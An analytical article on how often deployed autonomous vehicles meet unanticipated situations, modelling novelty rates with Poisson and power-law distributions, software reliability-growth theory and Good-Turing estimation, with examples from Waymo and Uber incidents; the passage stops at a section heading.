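# How often deployed autonomous systems meet situations nobody anticipated, and what that means for testing

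## What a new situation is, and which tail is in question

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task in the physical world without a person controlling each action. The best-known examples are self-driving cars, which companies now run as driverless taxis. Other examples include delivery robots, warehouse robots and drones. Engineers build these machines from written rules, recorded examples or both, test them, and then release them into streets and buildings that neither the rules nor the examples fully describe, so the machines eventually meet something new. How often that happens, and how much prior testing can do about it, depends a good deal on the definition of "new", which people who work on the subject have not agreed on.

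A person stands at the roadside with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole up, the car should stop and stay there until the worker turns the sign round to show "slow". Koopman, an engineer with some thirty years in self-driving safety, describes this pair of cases in the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Any respectable training set contains people, poles and stop signs. The two scenes differ in whether the pole stands in the ground, and in hints such as a high-visibility vest or a construction site that may be out of sight round the corner. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a real sequence from an American street in which a worker shows "STOP" and then, as a truck goes by, "SLOW".

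It is unclear whether the hand-held sign counts as a new situation. No object in the scene is new, and every designer of a self-driving car has presumably thought about road workers. But a car that has learnt to stop and then go when the way looks clear may still drive into the roadworks.

### Unanticipated, absent from the data, or too hard

People call a situation novel when the designers did not anticipate it, when it is missing from the data they used for training or testing, or when the system cannot handle it. These conditions overlap often enough to be confused, but some real situations meet only one or two of them.

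In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental software struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official report on the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although the car's radar had detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before the impact. People cross streets outside crosswalks every day in any city, so the situation was new only relative to the designers' assumptions. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA defines a novel situation in the same way, as one that violates explicit or implicit assumptions in a system's model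 of the world.

A Google test car met the reverse case, a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. John Krafcik, then head of the project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, said nobody had written a line of code for that. WardsAuto reported that the car nevertheless waited for the way to clear and went on. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) explains that the same basic principles guide the car whether or not it has encountered the exact situation before. An earlier press account, *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (2014), describes the car stopping and going no farther. Perhaps the two accounts of the car's behavior describe the same stop at different moments. If they conflict, the difference matters, because the car handled the situation only if it could continue without a person rescuing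 it.

A system can also handle a new situation correctly by luck. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) imagine a road sign that requires a stop but is absent from the training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the car stops, and probably nobody learns of the error.

Designers do expect school buses, but cars still get them wrong. Tech Brew (2026) says Waymo's trouble with them isn't an edge case, because the buses are fairly common. Adding examples may not fix the problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for the buses.

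The car industry's standard for such weaknesses, ISO 21448, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the method as shrinking the group of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous until no unreasonable risk remains. A count of unknown scenarios alone would group the duck encounter, which was harmless, with the jaywalker encounter, which was lethal for that design.

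Sources also define "edge case" differently. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter in a scenario, and uses "corner case" for a combination of such values. The entry's first version, from January 2020, also required the conditions to challenge the system's capabilities, but BSI had dropped that requirement by June of that year. Koopman instead counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Similarly, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents a driving dataset, counts night driving as long-tail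 data because 88% of the recordings come from daytime.

So an edge case may be rare in the world or rare in the data, and a count of edge cases means little unless we know which kind was counted. Koopman's definition, under which any mistake by the vehicle not caused by an equipment defect shows that it met an edge case, seems too broad. Failures could then never be evidence about how many edge cases there are, because the definition already attributes every such failure to one. The school buses also suggest that some mistakes have a cause other than scarce data.

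### One kind or a thousand

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) distinguish an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary scene from a shift in general conditions, such as fog, that alters the whole image but leaves the objects in it familiar. The shift can be mild, as in Koopman's example of a damp road, which is halfway between the dry days and the wet days in the training data. New combinations of familiar things fit this distinction less well. For Schmidt and colleagues, whether a known object in an unusual place is a corner case depends on the model's sensitivity to location. Dataset builders have drawn up longer taxonomies.

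New objects, conditions and combinations also arise in different ways. New objects tend to appear one by one. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which nobody had foreseen and which a detector would generally have classed as a pedestrian. A change in conditions can reach a whole fleet in the same hour. Combinations multiply quickly: the 15 categories of object that Ghosh and colleagues label in work zones allow 105 pairs and 455 triples, even before counting differences in where the objects stand or what the signs say. Most of these combinations need no special treatment. A cone beside a fence calls for much the same driving as a cone beside a barrier, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to how many things an engineer has to get right.

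A better unit is the kind of situation, meaning a class of circumstances that one fix would deal with. The number of new situations then depends heavily on how broadly the classes are defined. Ghosh and colleagues write that no two work zones are truly alike, and *Dash2Sim* (2026), on turning dashcam video into simulated drives, notes that a typical one may combine rare objects, layouts and behaviour. The *ROADWork* collection covers more than 5,000 zones and 8,242 signs, which carry 62 types of graphic and 360 different texts. Someone who treats "work zone" as one kind will find nothing new after the first morning, while someone who treats every zone as its own kind will keep finding new ones and report a very heavy tail, even though the cars have driven the same roads.

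Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, make the choice explicit. They measure how dissimilar a state of the world $w'$ is from each state $w$ in the system's experience so far, $E_t$, and call it novel if even the nearest one is too far away:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D(w, w') > \delta$$

Somebody has to choose the measure $D$ and the threshold $\delta$ for each task. Raising $\delta$ merges kinds, and lowering it splits them. The framework also distinguishes between novelty in the world, novelty in what the sensors register, and what the system flags as new. It treats "managed" novelty, which reduces performance little or not at all, as a separate category. The test case was a simulated cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Changing gravity or the length of the pole, within reason, did not harm a controller tuned for the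 old values, but adding a constant sideways force did.

Since $E_t$ is one system's history, whether a situation is novel in this sense depends on the system. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects that nobody can then compare two systems on the same novelty unless their past experience is identical, and defines novelty relative to the environment instead. The objection is fair for a benchmark, but a deployed fleet's novelty rate should depend on its history, because the rate is how often, per mile or per hour, the fleet meets a kind of situation it has not met before. Two companies' rates are therefore not directly comparable.

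Grouping events by the fix they need does not always settle whether they are one kind of situation or two, either. In May 2026 Waymo took its taxis off the freeways after trouble in construction zones, while stating that its cars safely navigate such zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). Waymo then filed a recall notice with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area in which cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. These could count as one kind of situation because Waymo filed one recall for them, but the remedy combines better recognition of the zones, a new order of priority among hazards, lower speeds where the car may be in a zone, and operational changes to identify planned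 works in advance.

The failure rate also depends on how situations are classed. Thirteen events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, at 10,000 zones a day, come to about one per 29,000 zones, though the notice alludes to other events. But most of those zones were presumably on ordinary streets. The rate for closed freeways alone must have been higher, perhaps much higher, and Waymo did not publish how many closed freeways its cars had encountered.

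### Three distributions with one name

"Long tail" and "heavy tail" are also used loosely, for at least three different distributions. *SAIL* (2026), on predicting the paths of other road users, states that the literature has no consistent definition of a long-tail trajectory, and that defining one by frequency alone or by prediction error alone misses critical cases.

How often a system meets something new depends on how encounters are distributed across kinds of situation. If every kind is ranked by its share of encounters, with the most common at the top, the tail is the rare kinds at the bottom. The tail is heavy if there are so many of these rare kinds that together they still make up a substantial share of encounters after long exposure. This is what Koopman means when describing huge numbers of unlikely events whose combined risk nobody can ignore.

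Harm spreads over events, and that is a separate matter. The rear-end collision is one familiar kind, and its results run from a scratched bumper to several deaths. Safety standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so that, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, rare severe events can weigh as much as frequent mild ones. Koopman's own illustration slides from one distribution to the other. Record the payouts on a million tickets for Powerball, an American lottery, and the data will almost certainly contain no grand prize, though that is the payout that matters most. True, but a lottery has a short, published list of prizes. It has a severity tail: few kinds of outcome, one of them enormous. A city street could have the reverse, thousands of rare kinds and most of them harmless. (Koopman does say that the essay aims at intuition rather than rigour.)

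In mathematics, a heavy tail usually describes the distribution of one measured quantity, such as speed or braking distance. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most combinations of distance and speed nothing happens, but near the edge of safe operation a collision occurs if the car in front brakes abruptly. Abrecht and colleagues call this sort of tail heavy if no exponential curve bounds its probabilities. Suppose one stop in a thousand needs more than some distance $x$. If stopping distances follow an exponential distribution, one in a million needs more than $2x$. If instead, beyond $x$, the probability of exceeding a distance is inversely proportional to its square, one in 4,000 does.

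That definition applies only to quantities that can be placed on a number line, and kinds of situation, such as a flooded road or a road worker, cannot. One can still rank kinds by frequency and describe the ranking in the same terms, but a heavy tail in one of these three distributions implies nothing about the other two.

Both what further testing can still find and how to estimate what it has missed depend on how situations are spread over kinds. Disengagement reports, requests for remote help, recalls, edge-case datasets and robot failure logs are evidence about that spread to the extent that readers can use them to tell one kind from another. Whether a fleet is safe enough is a question about harm, which crash statistics can address without sorting crashes into kinds. Engineers use measured quantities when they try to infer collision frequency from near misses or steer simulated tests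 towards the edge of safe operation.

### Drivers, exposure and a rate per mile

Makers design a car for certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day, known together as its operational design domain. If snow is outside the domain, the designers have anticipated it and excluded it. But Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify a domain in full detail. For example, "city streets, dry, by day" leaves open what to do about scooters, ducks and hand-held signs.

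In supervised operation, a safety driver keeps the car inside its domain by watching the road and taking over when necessary. Koopman and Widen stress that in driverless operation the automated system is responsible by default for staying within the domain and for responding safely when events force the car out of it. The system typically brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, and may request remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere. Stopping can also be dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and so obstructed emergency crews.

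Tests with a safety driver and driverless operation produce different records. A cautious safety driver takes over early, sometimes when the car would have managed, and each such switch to manual driving during testing is a disengagement. A driverless car in difficulty may request help, stop or crash. If it handles the situation badly but gets through unharmed, there may be nothing an outsider can count.

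Any count of these events needs a denominator. Exposure is the number of miles, hours or tasks over which someone has observed the system, and dividing events by miles gives a rate per mile. Miles are not interchangeable, since no amount of driving on city streets would have exposed Waymo's trouble with closed freeways. Within one sort of driving, though, suppose that a kind of situation turns up on average $\lambda$ times per mile, at a steady rate and with each encounter independent of the rest. The number of encounters $N$ in $M$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution:

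$$P(N = k) = \frac{(\lambda M)^k e^{-\lambda M}}{k!}$$

If a kind of situation occurs at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of not encountering it in $M$ miles is $e^{-\lambda M}$. For a kind that occurs on average once per million miles, that chance is about 90% in a test programme of 100,000 miles, 37% in one million miles, and 5% in three million.

The weak assumption is that the events are independent. Of the thirteen events in Waymo's notice, one occurred on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. In a Poisson process averaging thirteen events in 38 days, the probability of seven or more on any given day is below one in ten million. It is much more likely that cars with the same software met the same closures. This is correlated novelty, in which one unusual event confronts many vehicles at once. Where it occurs, it makes sense to count occasions rather than cars.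 This gives three occasions, one for each day, which is very little data for estimating a rate.

The formula also covers only one kind of situation at a time, but a road presents a great many kinds, each with its own $\lambda$. A few fairly common kinds or a vast number of very rare ones can produce the same total of unsafe "surprises" per mile, the quantity Koopman (2018) used in a talk on testing.

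## How the shape of the tail limits what testing can find

If kind $i$ turns up $r_i$ times per mile on average, the chance that a fleet has still not met it after $t$ miles is, as before, $e^{-r_i t}$. Until the fleet meets it, the kind adds $r_i$ to the rate at which something new turns up. Afterwards it adds nothing. Summing over all the kinds gives the expected novelty rate after $t$ miles:

$$R(t) = \sum_i r_i e^{-r_i t}$$

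The expected number of kinds met so far is $K(t) = \sum_i (1 - e^{-r_i t})$, and $R(t)$ is the slope of that curve.

*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985), a report for NASA, uses the same equations to model software failures. In the model, each design flaw in a program causes failures at its own rate, and programmers remove the flaw the first time it causes a failure. The model also applies to cars if we assume that a car fails whenever it meets a new kind of situation, that engineers repair the weakness at once, and that every repair works and breaks nothing else. The novelty rate $R(t)$ is then also the failure rate after $t$ miles of testing. The assumptions about repairs are far too optimistic, so any limits on testing that remain under them are not due to careless engineering.

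### Two roads with the same rate of surprises

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives two examples, both starting from one unsafe "surprise" per million miles. In each, the developer tests for a billion miles, which Koopman estimates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

If the surprises come from 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the test programme meets each kind about ten times. The chance of missing a given kind is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the expected rate falls from one surprise per million miles to one per 22 billion miles. That rate is an average over many hypothetical programmes. More than 99% of them would find every kind, and nearly all the others would miss only one, which would still occur once per 100 million miles.

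If the surprises come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the chance that a billion-mile test programme misses any given kind is $e^{-0.01}$, or about 99%. The programme finds about 995 kinds. Its engineers make about ten times as many repairs as they would if there were only 100 kinds, but the rate falls only from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

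After only five million miles, nobody could tell these two roads apart. Each would have produced about five surprises, and even on the road with only 100 kinds of surprise, those five would probably all be of different kinds.

Koopman calls the obstacle the "heavy tail testing ceiling", and claimed in a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by simply driving, failing and fixing. "Ceiling" is a bit strong for the worked example, because testing does eventually work, though it takes a thousand times as many miles. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the rate halves after 69 billion miles, and after a trillion miles it has fallen by the same factor that a billion miles achieves with 100 kinds. The example is also hypothetical, and Koopman's own slide about the real world puts a question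 mark after "heavy tail distribution".

### When kinds follow a power law

Some kinds of real situation are presumably rarer than others. A power law is the usual way to describe rates that span many orders of magnitude. Let the number of kinds with rates between $r$ and $r + dr$ be $c\,r^{-(1+a)}\,dr$, where $c$ sets the overall number of kinds and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavy the tail is.

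There are $10^a$ times as many kinds of situation that are ten times as rare. If $a = 0.8$, there are 6.3 times as many of these rarer kinds, and together they account for 63% as many encounters as the more common kinds. If $a = 0.2$, there are 1.6 times as many, and they account for only 16% as many encounters, so rarer kinds soon add little to the total.

With so many kinds, an integral can replace the sum in the novelty rate:

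$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty r e^{-rt}\, c\, r^{-(1+a)}\, dr = c\int_0^\infty r^{-a} e^{-rt}\, dr$$

Substituting $u = rt$ takes $t$ outside the integral:

$$R(t) = c\, t^{-(1-a)} \int_0^\infty u^{-a} e^{-u}\, du = c\,\Gamma(1-a)\, t^{-(1-a)}$$

The remaining integral, which mathematicians write as $\Gamma(1-a)$, is just a number. The novelty rate therefore falls as $t$ to the power $-(1-a)$. Adding it up from the first mile to mile $t$ gives the number of kinds seen, which grows as $t$ to the power $a$:

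$$K(t) = \frac{c\,\Gamma(1-a)}{a}\, t^{a}$$

Miller obtains the same growth for software flaws. The formula fails for the first few miles because it allows some kinds of situation to occur at arbitrarily high rates, while on a real road no kind occurs more often than the most common one. The formula becomes accurate once the fleet has met the common kinds many times.

Dividing the two results gives $R(t) = a\,K(t)/t$. Since $K(t)/t$ is the average number of new kinds per mile over the fleet's whole history, $a$ is the current novelty rate as a fraction of that average. For example, a fleet that has found 1,000 kinds in 100 million miles has averaged one new kind per 100,000 miles. If $a = 0.8$, it now finds one per 125,000 miles.

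To halve the novelty rate, the fleet has to multiply its total miles by $2^{1/(1-a)}$. The table gives total miles as a multiple of those already driven.

| $a$ | Novelty rate falls as | Total miles to halve it | Total miles to cut it to a tenth | Effect of ten times the miles on kinds seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | $1/t$ | 2 times | 10 times | adds a constant number |
| 0.5 | $1/t^{0.5}$ | 4 times | 100 times | 3.2 times as many |
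| 0.8 | $1/t^{0.2}$ | 32 times | 100,000 times | 6.3 times as many |

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles and still meets a new kind of situation every 100,000 miles. To reduce that rate to one per million miles, it would have to drive a total of a billion miles if $a$ is close to 0, ten billion if $a = 0.5$, and ten trillion if $a = 0.8$. A company could plan for a billion miles, but no company could plan for ten trillion.

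Miller shows that at the other limit, as $a$ approaches 1, the suitably scaled model becomes a process with a constant failure rate, which testing does not reduce. When $a$ is exactly 1, the rates follow Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second most common word in a text occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

Testing done before a record begins also affects the record's shape. If engineers have already found and repaired problems over $b$ miles, the remaining kinds are mostly rare, and the novelty rate becomes proportional to $(t+b)^{-(1-a)}$. Miller interprets a parameter of the software models in the same way, as a measure of previous debugging. With $a = 0.5$ and 20 million miles of earlier driving, the first million miles on the record lower the rate by only 2%, and halving it takes 60 million miles. Someone who saw only the first few million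 miles could easily mistake this slow decline for a ceiling.

### The same problem in software

Decades before the first robotaxi service, software engineers had noticed that large programs improve more slowly under testing than small ones. By the formula for a single kind of situation, a program with one bug improves exponentially. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) point out in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* that large systems improve much more slowly, with the chance that the $t$-th test fails falling roughly as $k/t$, for some constant $k$.

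Adams first measured this in a 1984 study of faults in IBM's mainframe operating systems. About 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, while about a third almost never caused one. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that Adams's study is one of the few to include usage data, which existed because IBM charged customers by how much they used the machines. Without usage data, it is impossible to calculate failure rates from a list of faults.

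Phillips, also at IBM, observed that the number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate, which is the power law above. Brady and colleagues find that the density in Adams's data goes as $r^{-1.5}$ for the more frequent faults and as $r^{-1}$ for the rarer ones. In the notation used here, $a$ drops from about 0.5 to about 0 as testing goes on, so this tail becomes lighter. Their estimate depends on reading Adams's tables as the density multiplied by the rate. They think Adams was wrong to treat the tables as the density itself, which would change the exponent by 1.

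Experiments also suggest that $a$ is close to 0. In work Miller describes, Nagel put two programmers' versions of the same program through 50 separate debugging runs each to estimate every bug's rate. The rates roughly formed a geometric series, each a constant fraction of the one before. That puts equal numbers of bugs in every tenfold range of rates, which is the limit $a \to 0$. In this limit, the failure rate is proportional to $1/(t+b)$ and the number of bugs found grows logarithmically. Software engineers call this the Musa-Okumoto model. Miller expected it to fit often, and reports that Musa and Okumoto's own study of real projects confirmed this.

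Brady and colleagues tried to explain why $k/t$ is so common. Their derivation uses ideas from thermodynamics, but a short argument gives its central inequality. Let $E(t)$ be the failure rate after $t$ tests. Since programmers remove bugs as fast as tests reveal them, the number removed is the area under the curve of $E$. The curve always falls, so a rectangle of area $E(t) \times t$ fits underneath it. That area cannot exceed the number of bugs removed, which is at most $N$, the number present at the start. Hence $E(t) \le N/t$.

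They then argue that large systems usually sit close to a limit of this form, so their reliability grows about as slowly as it can. The time between failures grows only in proportion to the time spent testing, so a program that has to run 10,000 hours between failures needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing.

The inequality holds for a finite number of bugs, but not every set of rates keeps a system close to the limit. In Koopman's example with 100,000 equally rare kinds, the rate stays almost flat for billions of miles and then falls sharply, without ever following $k/t$ for long. Systems seem to stay close to the limit only when the rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, as they were at IBM.

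Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, published a tighter limit, which needs only the number of faults $N$ and the time in use:

$$R(t) \le \frac{N}{e\,t}$$

After $t$ miles of testing, a fault with rate $r$ contributes $r e^{-rt}$ to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when $r = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$, so $N$ faults together contribute at most $N/(et)$. The worst fault after $t$ miles is therefore one that turns up about once in $t$ miles. Testing has probably already found more common faults, and rarer ones cause few failures.

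Bishop and Bloomfield present this bound as a worst case, not a best estimate. For Koopman's 100 kinds of surprise, after a billion miles, it guarantees at least 27 million miles between surprises, while the expected distance is 22 billion. For 100,000 kinds it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is useless because the fleet started with a million miles between surprises. The bound is valuable if $N$ is known to be small. On a public road nobody knows $N$, and it is infinite if the rates follow a power law that continues down to zero.

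A later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argues that the structure of programs naturally produces failure rates close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. It argues that this allows a less pessimistic bound. The rates of situations on roads could follow a similar distribution. If a situation needs several independent conditions at once, its rate is a product of probabilities, so the logarithm of the rate is a sum, and sums tend towards a bell curve.

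Over a limited range, a log-normal distribution looks like a power law, but the apparent $a$ shrinks toward rarer kinds and reaches 0 at the median. In Adams's data, $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0, which is consistent with a log-normal distribution at least in direction. If situations on roads followed such a distribution, a power law fitted to early miles would overstate how many rare kinds remain.

I would not be a safe inference, however, to take any value of $a$ from mainframes and apply it to streets.

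A program's finite number of lines limits how many bugs it can have, but nothing similar limits the number of situations that can arise on streets. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to adapt software reliability methods to AI systems, using miles instead of running time. Statisticians have already fitted models of this kind to California's disengagement records.

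Brady and colleagues show that when software failures follow $k/t$, a rarely used component contributes as much to the failure rate as one that runs constantly, because testers have also exercised it less. For cars, suppose that freeways make up 1% of a fleet's miles and city streets the rest, and that both have the same distribution of kinds. If $a$ is near 0, the freeways produce about as many new kinds as the streets. If $a = 0.5$, they produce about a tenth as many, which is still ten times their share of the miles.

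### Why a growing fleet reports more new problems

A fleet that drives $m$ miles a week meets $m \times R(t)$ new kinds a week. If it grows by a constant percentage, its weekly miles stay proportional to its total miles, so that $m = gt$ for some constant $g$. The number of new kinds per week is then

$$g\,t \times c\,\Gamma(1-a)\,t^{-(1-a)} = g\,c\,\Gamma(1-a)\,t^{a}$$

Suppose the number of kinds of situation a fleet has met grows in proportion to its total miles raised to a power $a$ between 0 and 1. As the fleet drives more, it meets fewer new kinds per mile, but if its weekly miles grow in proportion to its total, it meets more new kinds per week. For example, let $a = 0.5$, and take a fleet that has driven 100 million miles, drives a million a week and meets a new kind every 100,000 miles, or ten a week. Once its total and weekly miles have both quadrupled, it meets a new kind every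 200,000 miles, or twenty a week.

Slower growth changes the result. If the company adds the same number of cars every week, total miles grow as the square of the time $w$, and the number of new kinds found per week scales as $w^{2a-1}$. That number rises only if $a$ is above 0.5. In a fleet of constant size, it always falls.

Koopman's rule of thumb in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* is that every tenfold growth in a fleet turns new quirks into problems. A fleet of about 100 cars has to deal with wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street. At about 1,000 cars, Koopman expects frequent situations that people would muddle through but the car can't handle, and cites a Waymo car that could not deal with a road closed by a grass fire, so a police officer had to get in and move it.

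In the model, a tenfold increase in exposure mostly uncovers kinds of situation that are up to ten times as rare as those already found. Each new batch is the same size as the last when $a$ is near 0, and about three times as large when $a = 0.5$. If the tail were light, the batches would shrink. The rule of thumb therefore implies that the tail is at least fairly heavy, although Koopman supports the rule with examples rather than counts.

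The industry is growing as the calculation assumes. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo, Tesla and Zoox are all expanding, and quotes an expert's prediction that "the more they scale, the more edge cases they'll find". This can happen even if the cars improve every month, so a rising number of strange incidents in the news is poor evidence that the cars are getting worse. However, city officials who have to send police officers to move the cars will care more about the number of incidents per week than the rate per mile.

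### If the system copes without a repair

The model so far counts every new kind of situation as a failure, which is too harsh. Google's test car had no instructions about ducks and apparently coped. Suppose the system safely handles a share $h$ of new kinds at the first encounter, and $h$ is the same for common and rare kinds. The failure rate is then $(1-h)R(t)$, which is lower than before but falls just as slowly, in proportion, with further testing.

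A system's ability to handle new kinds of situation matters more when the tail is heavy. A design change that halves the share of new kinds the system gets wrong has the same effect as multiplying the total miles by 4 if $a = 0.5$, and by 32 if $a = 0.8$. In a 2018 blog post, Koopman similarly concludes that vehicles will have to be robust to novelty and able to detect when they have met a surprise.

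A system may handle rarer kinds of situations less well because they resemble its training data less, which would give failures a heavier tail than the situations themselves. But it may also handle novelty better the more it has seen. If the share of new kinds it gets wrong falls as $t^{-b}$, where $b$ now measures how fast it learns to generalize, the failure rate falls as $t^{-(1-a+b)}$, and a large enough $b$ would greatly weaken the ceiling argument. It seems to me that the disagreement over whether more data will solve the problem is mainly about how large $b$ is, which no formula can settle.

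### If repairs fail or add faults

Suppose that each encounter leads to a successful repair with probability $p$. A kind then remains unrepaired after $t$ miles with probability $e^{-prt}$, and the failure rate is $R(pt)$, the same as if every repair had succeeded but the fleet had driven only $pt$ miles. Brady and colleagues mention a value of 0.85 for software. At that value, the failure rate is 18% higher than with perfect repair if $a$ is near 0, and 8% higher if $a = 0.5$. The failure rate still follows the same power of $t$, and the Bishop and Bloomfield bound still holds with $pt$ in place of $t$.

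Slow repairs also have a limited effect on the failure rate. If a repair takes $d$ fleet miles to arrive, the failure rate at mile $t$ is $R(t-d)$. For a fleet whose total miles double every year, a three-month delay raises the failure rate by about 9% at $a = 0.5$.

A weakness that nobody can repair is much more serious. Koopman suspects that when one neural network learns the whole driving task, engineers may struggle to find the training data that would correct a faulty behavior. If such weaknesses cause 5% of the failures at the start, the failure rate never falls below 5% of its initial level, whatever the value of $a$, so neither the power law nor the bound holds. The common weaknesses matter most because they keep causing failures at their full rate. Waymo's trouble with school buses is therefore more worrying than its trouble with any one unusual situation.

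Repairs can also introduce faults. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), on testing defence systems, includes a check for new failure modes after each round of repairs. A new fault about as common as the old one has the same effect as a failed repair, and a more common one shows up quickly in testing. A repair that replaces a common fault with several rare ones is more troublesome, because it lowers the failure rate at once but makes the tail heavier. Brady and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about this in software, where programmers can rerun old tests automatically, but those tests only cover situations that somebody has already recorded.

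### If the world changes

When a fleet opens in a new city, the situations it meets change immediately. Brady and colleagues observe that when one group of testers hands a program to another, the second group often finds important bugs quickly, because the first group's tests had removed only the bugs in the areas they focused on. Similarly, miles driven in Phoenix test a fleet on the kinds of situations that Phoenix shares with Boston, but hardly test it on snowbanks.

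The world also changes where the fleet already is, as it did when electric scooters appeared. Say that $n$ new kinds come into existence each year and stay, and that the fleet drives $V$ miles a year. In the long run the fleet meets these kinds as fast as they arise, which adds a floor to the novelty rate:

$$R(t) \approx c\,\Gamma(1-a)\,t^{-(1-a)} + \frac{n}{V}$$

Brady and colleagues derive the same form, with $k/t$ as the first term, for a species in which selection removes harmful mutations while new ones keep arising, and find that it agrees well with measurements of *E. coli* over 10,000 generations. For cars, the floor depends on fleet size. If 50 new kinds of situation arise each year, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year meets one every two million miles, and a fleet that drives a billion meets one every 20 million. Sharing repairs across many cars is an advantage, unless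 a new kind of situation reaches all of them on the same day.

But many kinds of situation disappear as detours end and street layouts and local habits change. If kinds last $L$ years on average before others, just as rare, replace them, experience older than that is of little use. The novelty rate then settles at roughly the level the fleet would have reached after $V \times L$ miles in an unchanging world. Unlike Koopman's example, this is a true limit. With $a = 0.5$, ten times as many cars would lower the settled rate about threefold, but another ten years with the same cars would not lower it.

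## How to estimate what has not yet been seen

The formula for the novelty rate requires the rate $r_i$ of every kind of situation, including the kinds nobody has met, and no fleet operator knows all of these rates. Biologists have the same difficulty when they trap animals in an unfamiliar forest, and statisticians have studied it since the 1940s as the "unseen species problem". Their methods need only the number of species, or here kinds of situation, seen exactly once, the number seen exactly twice, and so on.

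Take an invented log. A fleet drives a million miles and records 400 unusual events, which its engineers sort into 60 kinds:

| Times seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 25 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The eleven most common kinds turned up 8, 9, 11, 12, 15, 18, 22, 28, 37, 52 and 85 times.

### Kinds seen only once

If a log holds $n$ events and $f_1$ kinds that appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind is

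$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) repeats the statistician I. J. Good's account that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. In the invented log, the estimate is 25/400, or 6.25%. At 400 events per million miles, the fleet is currently meeting about 25 new kinds of event per million miles.

This works because, if events occur in random order, the next event compares to the log much as any logged event compares to the other 399. For 25 of the 400 events, the other 399 include none of the same kind, so the next event has about a 25 in 400 chance of being a new kind.

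The algebra gives the same answer. A kind with rate $r_i$ turns up exactly once in $t$ miles with probability $r_i t e^{-r_i t}$. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once:

$$E[f_1] = t\sum_i r_i e^{-r_i t} = t\,R(t)$$

So $f_1/t$ estimates the novelty rate $R(t)$ directly, whether the tail is heavy or light.

The estimate is rough when events are few. *NOVA* (2026), on the limits of discovery by AI, gives general error bounds of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 400 events that is 5 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. If each kind occurs independently at a steady rate, the standard error is smaller, at $\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}/t$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here the standard error is 6.7 per million miles, so the true rate is probably between 12 and 38 per million miles.

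The log also has to include encounters with kinds of situation that engineers have already fixed the system to handle. If it records only failures, and every repair works, each of the 60 kinds appears only once. Dividing 60 by a million miles then gives the average novelty rate since the first mile, which is higher than the current rate.

### Forecasting the next miles

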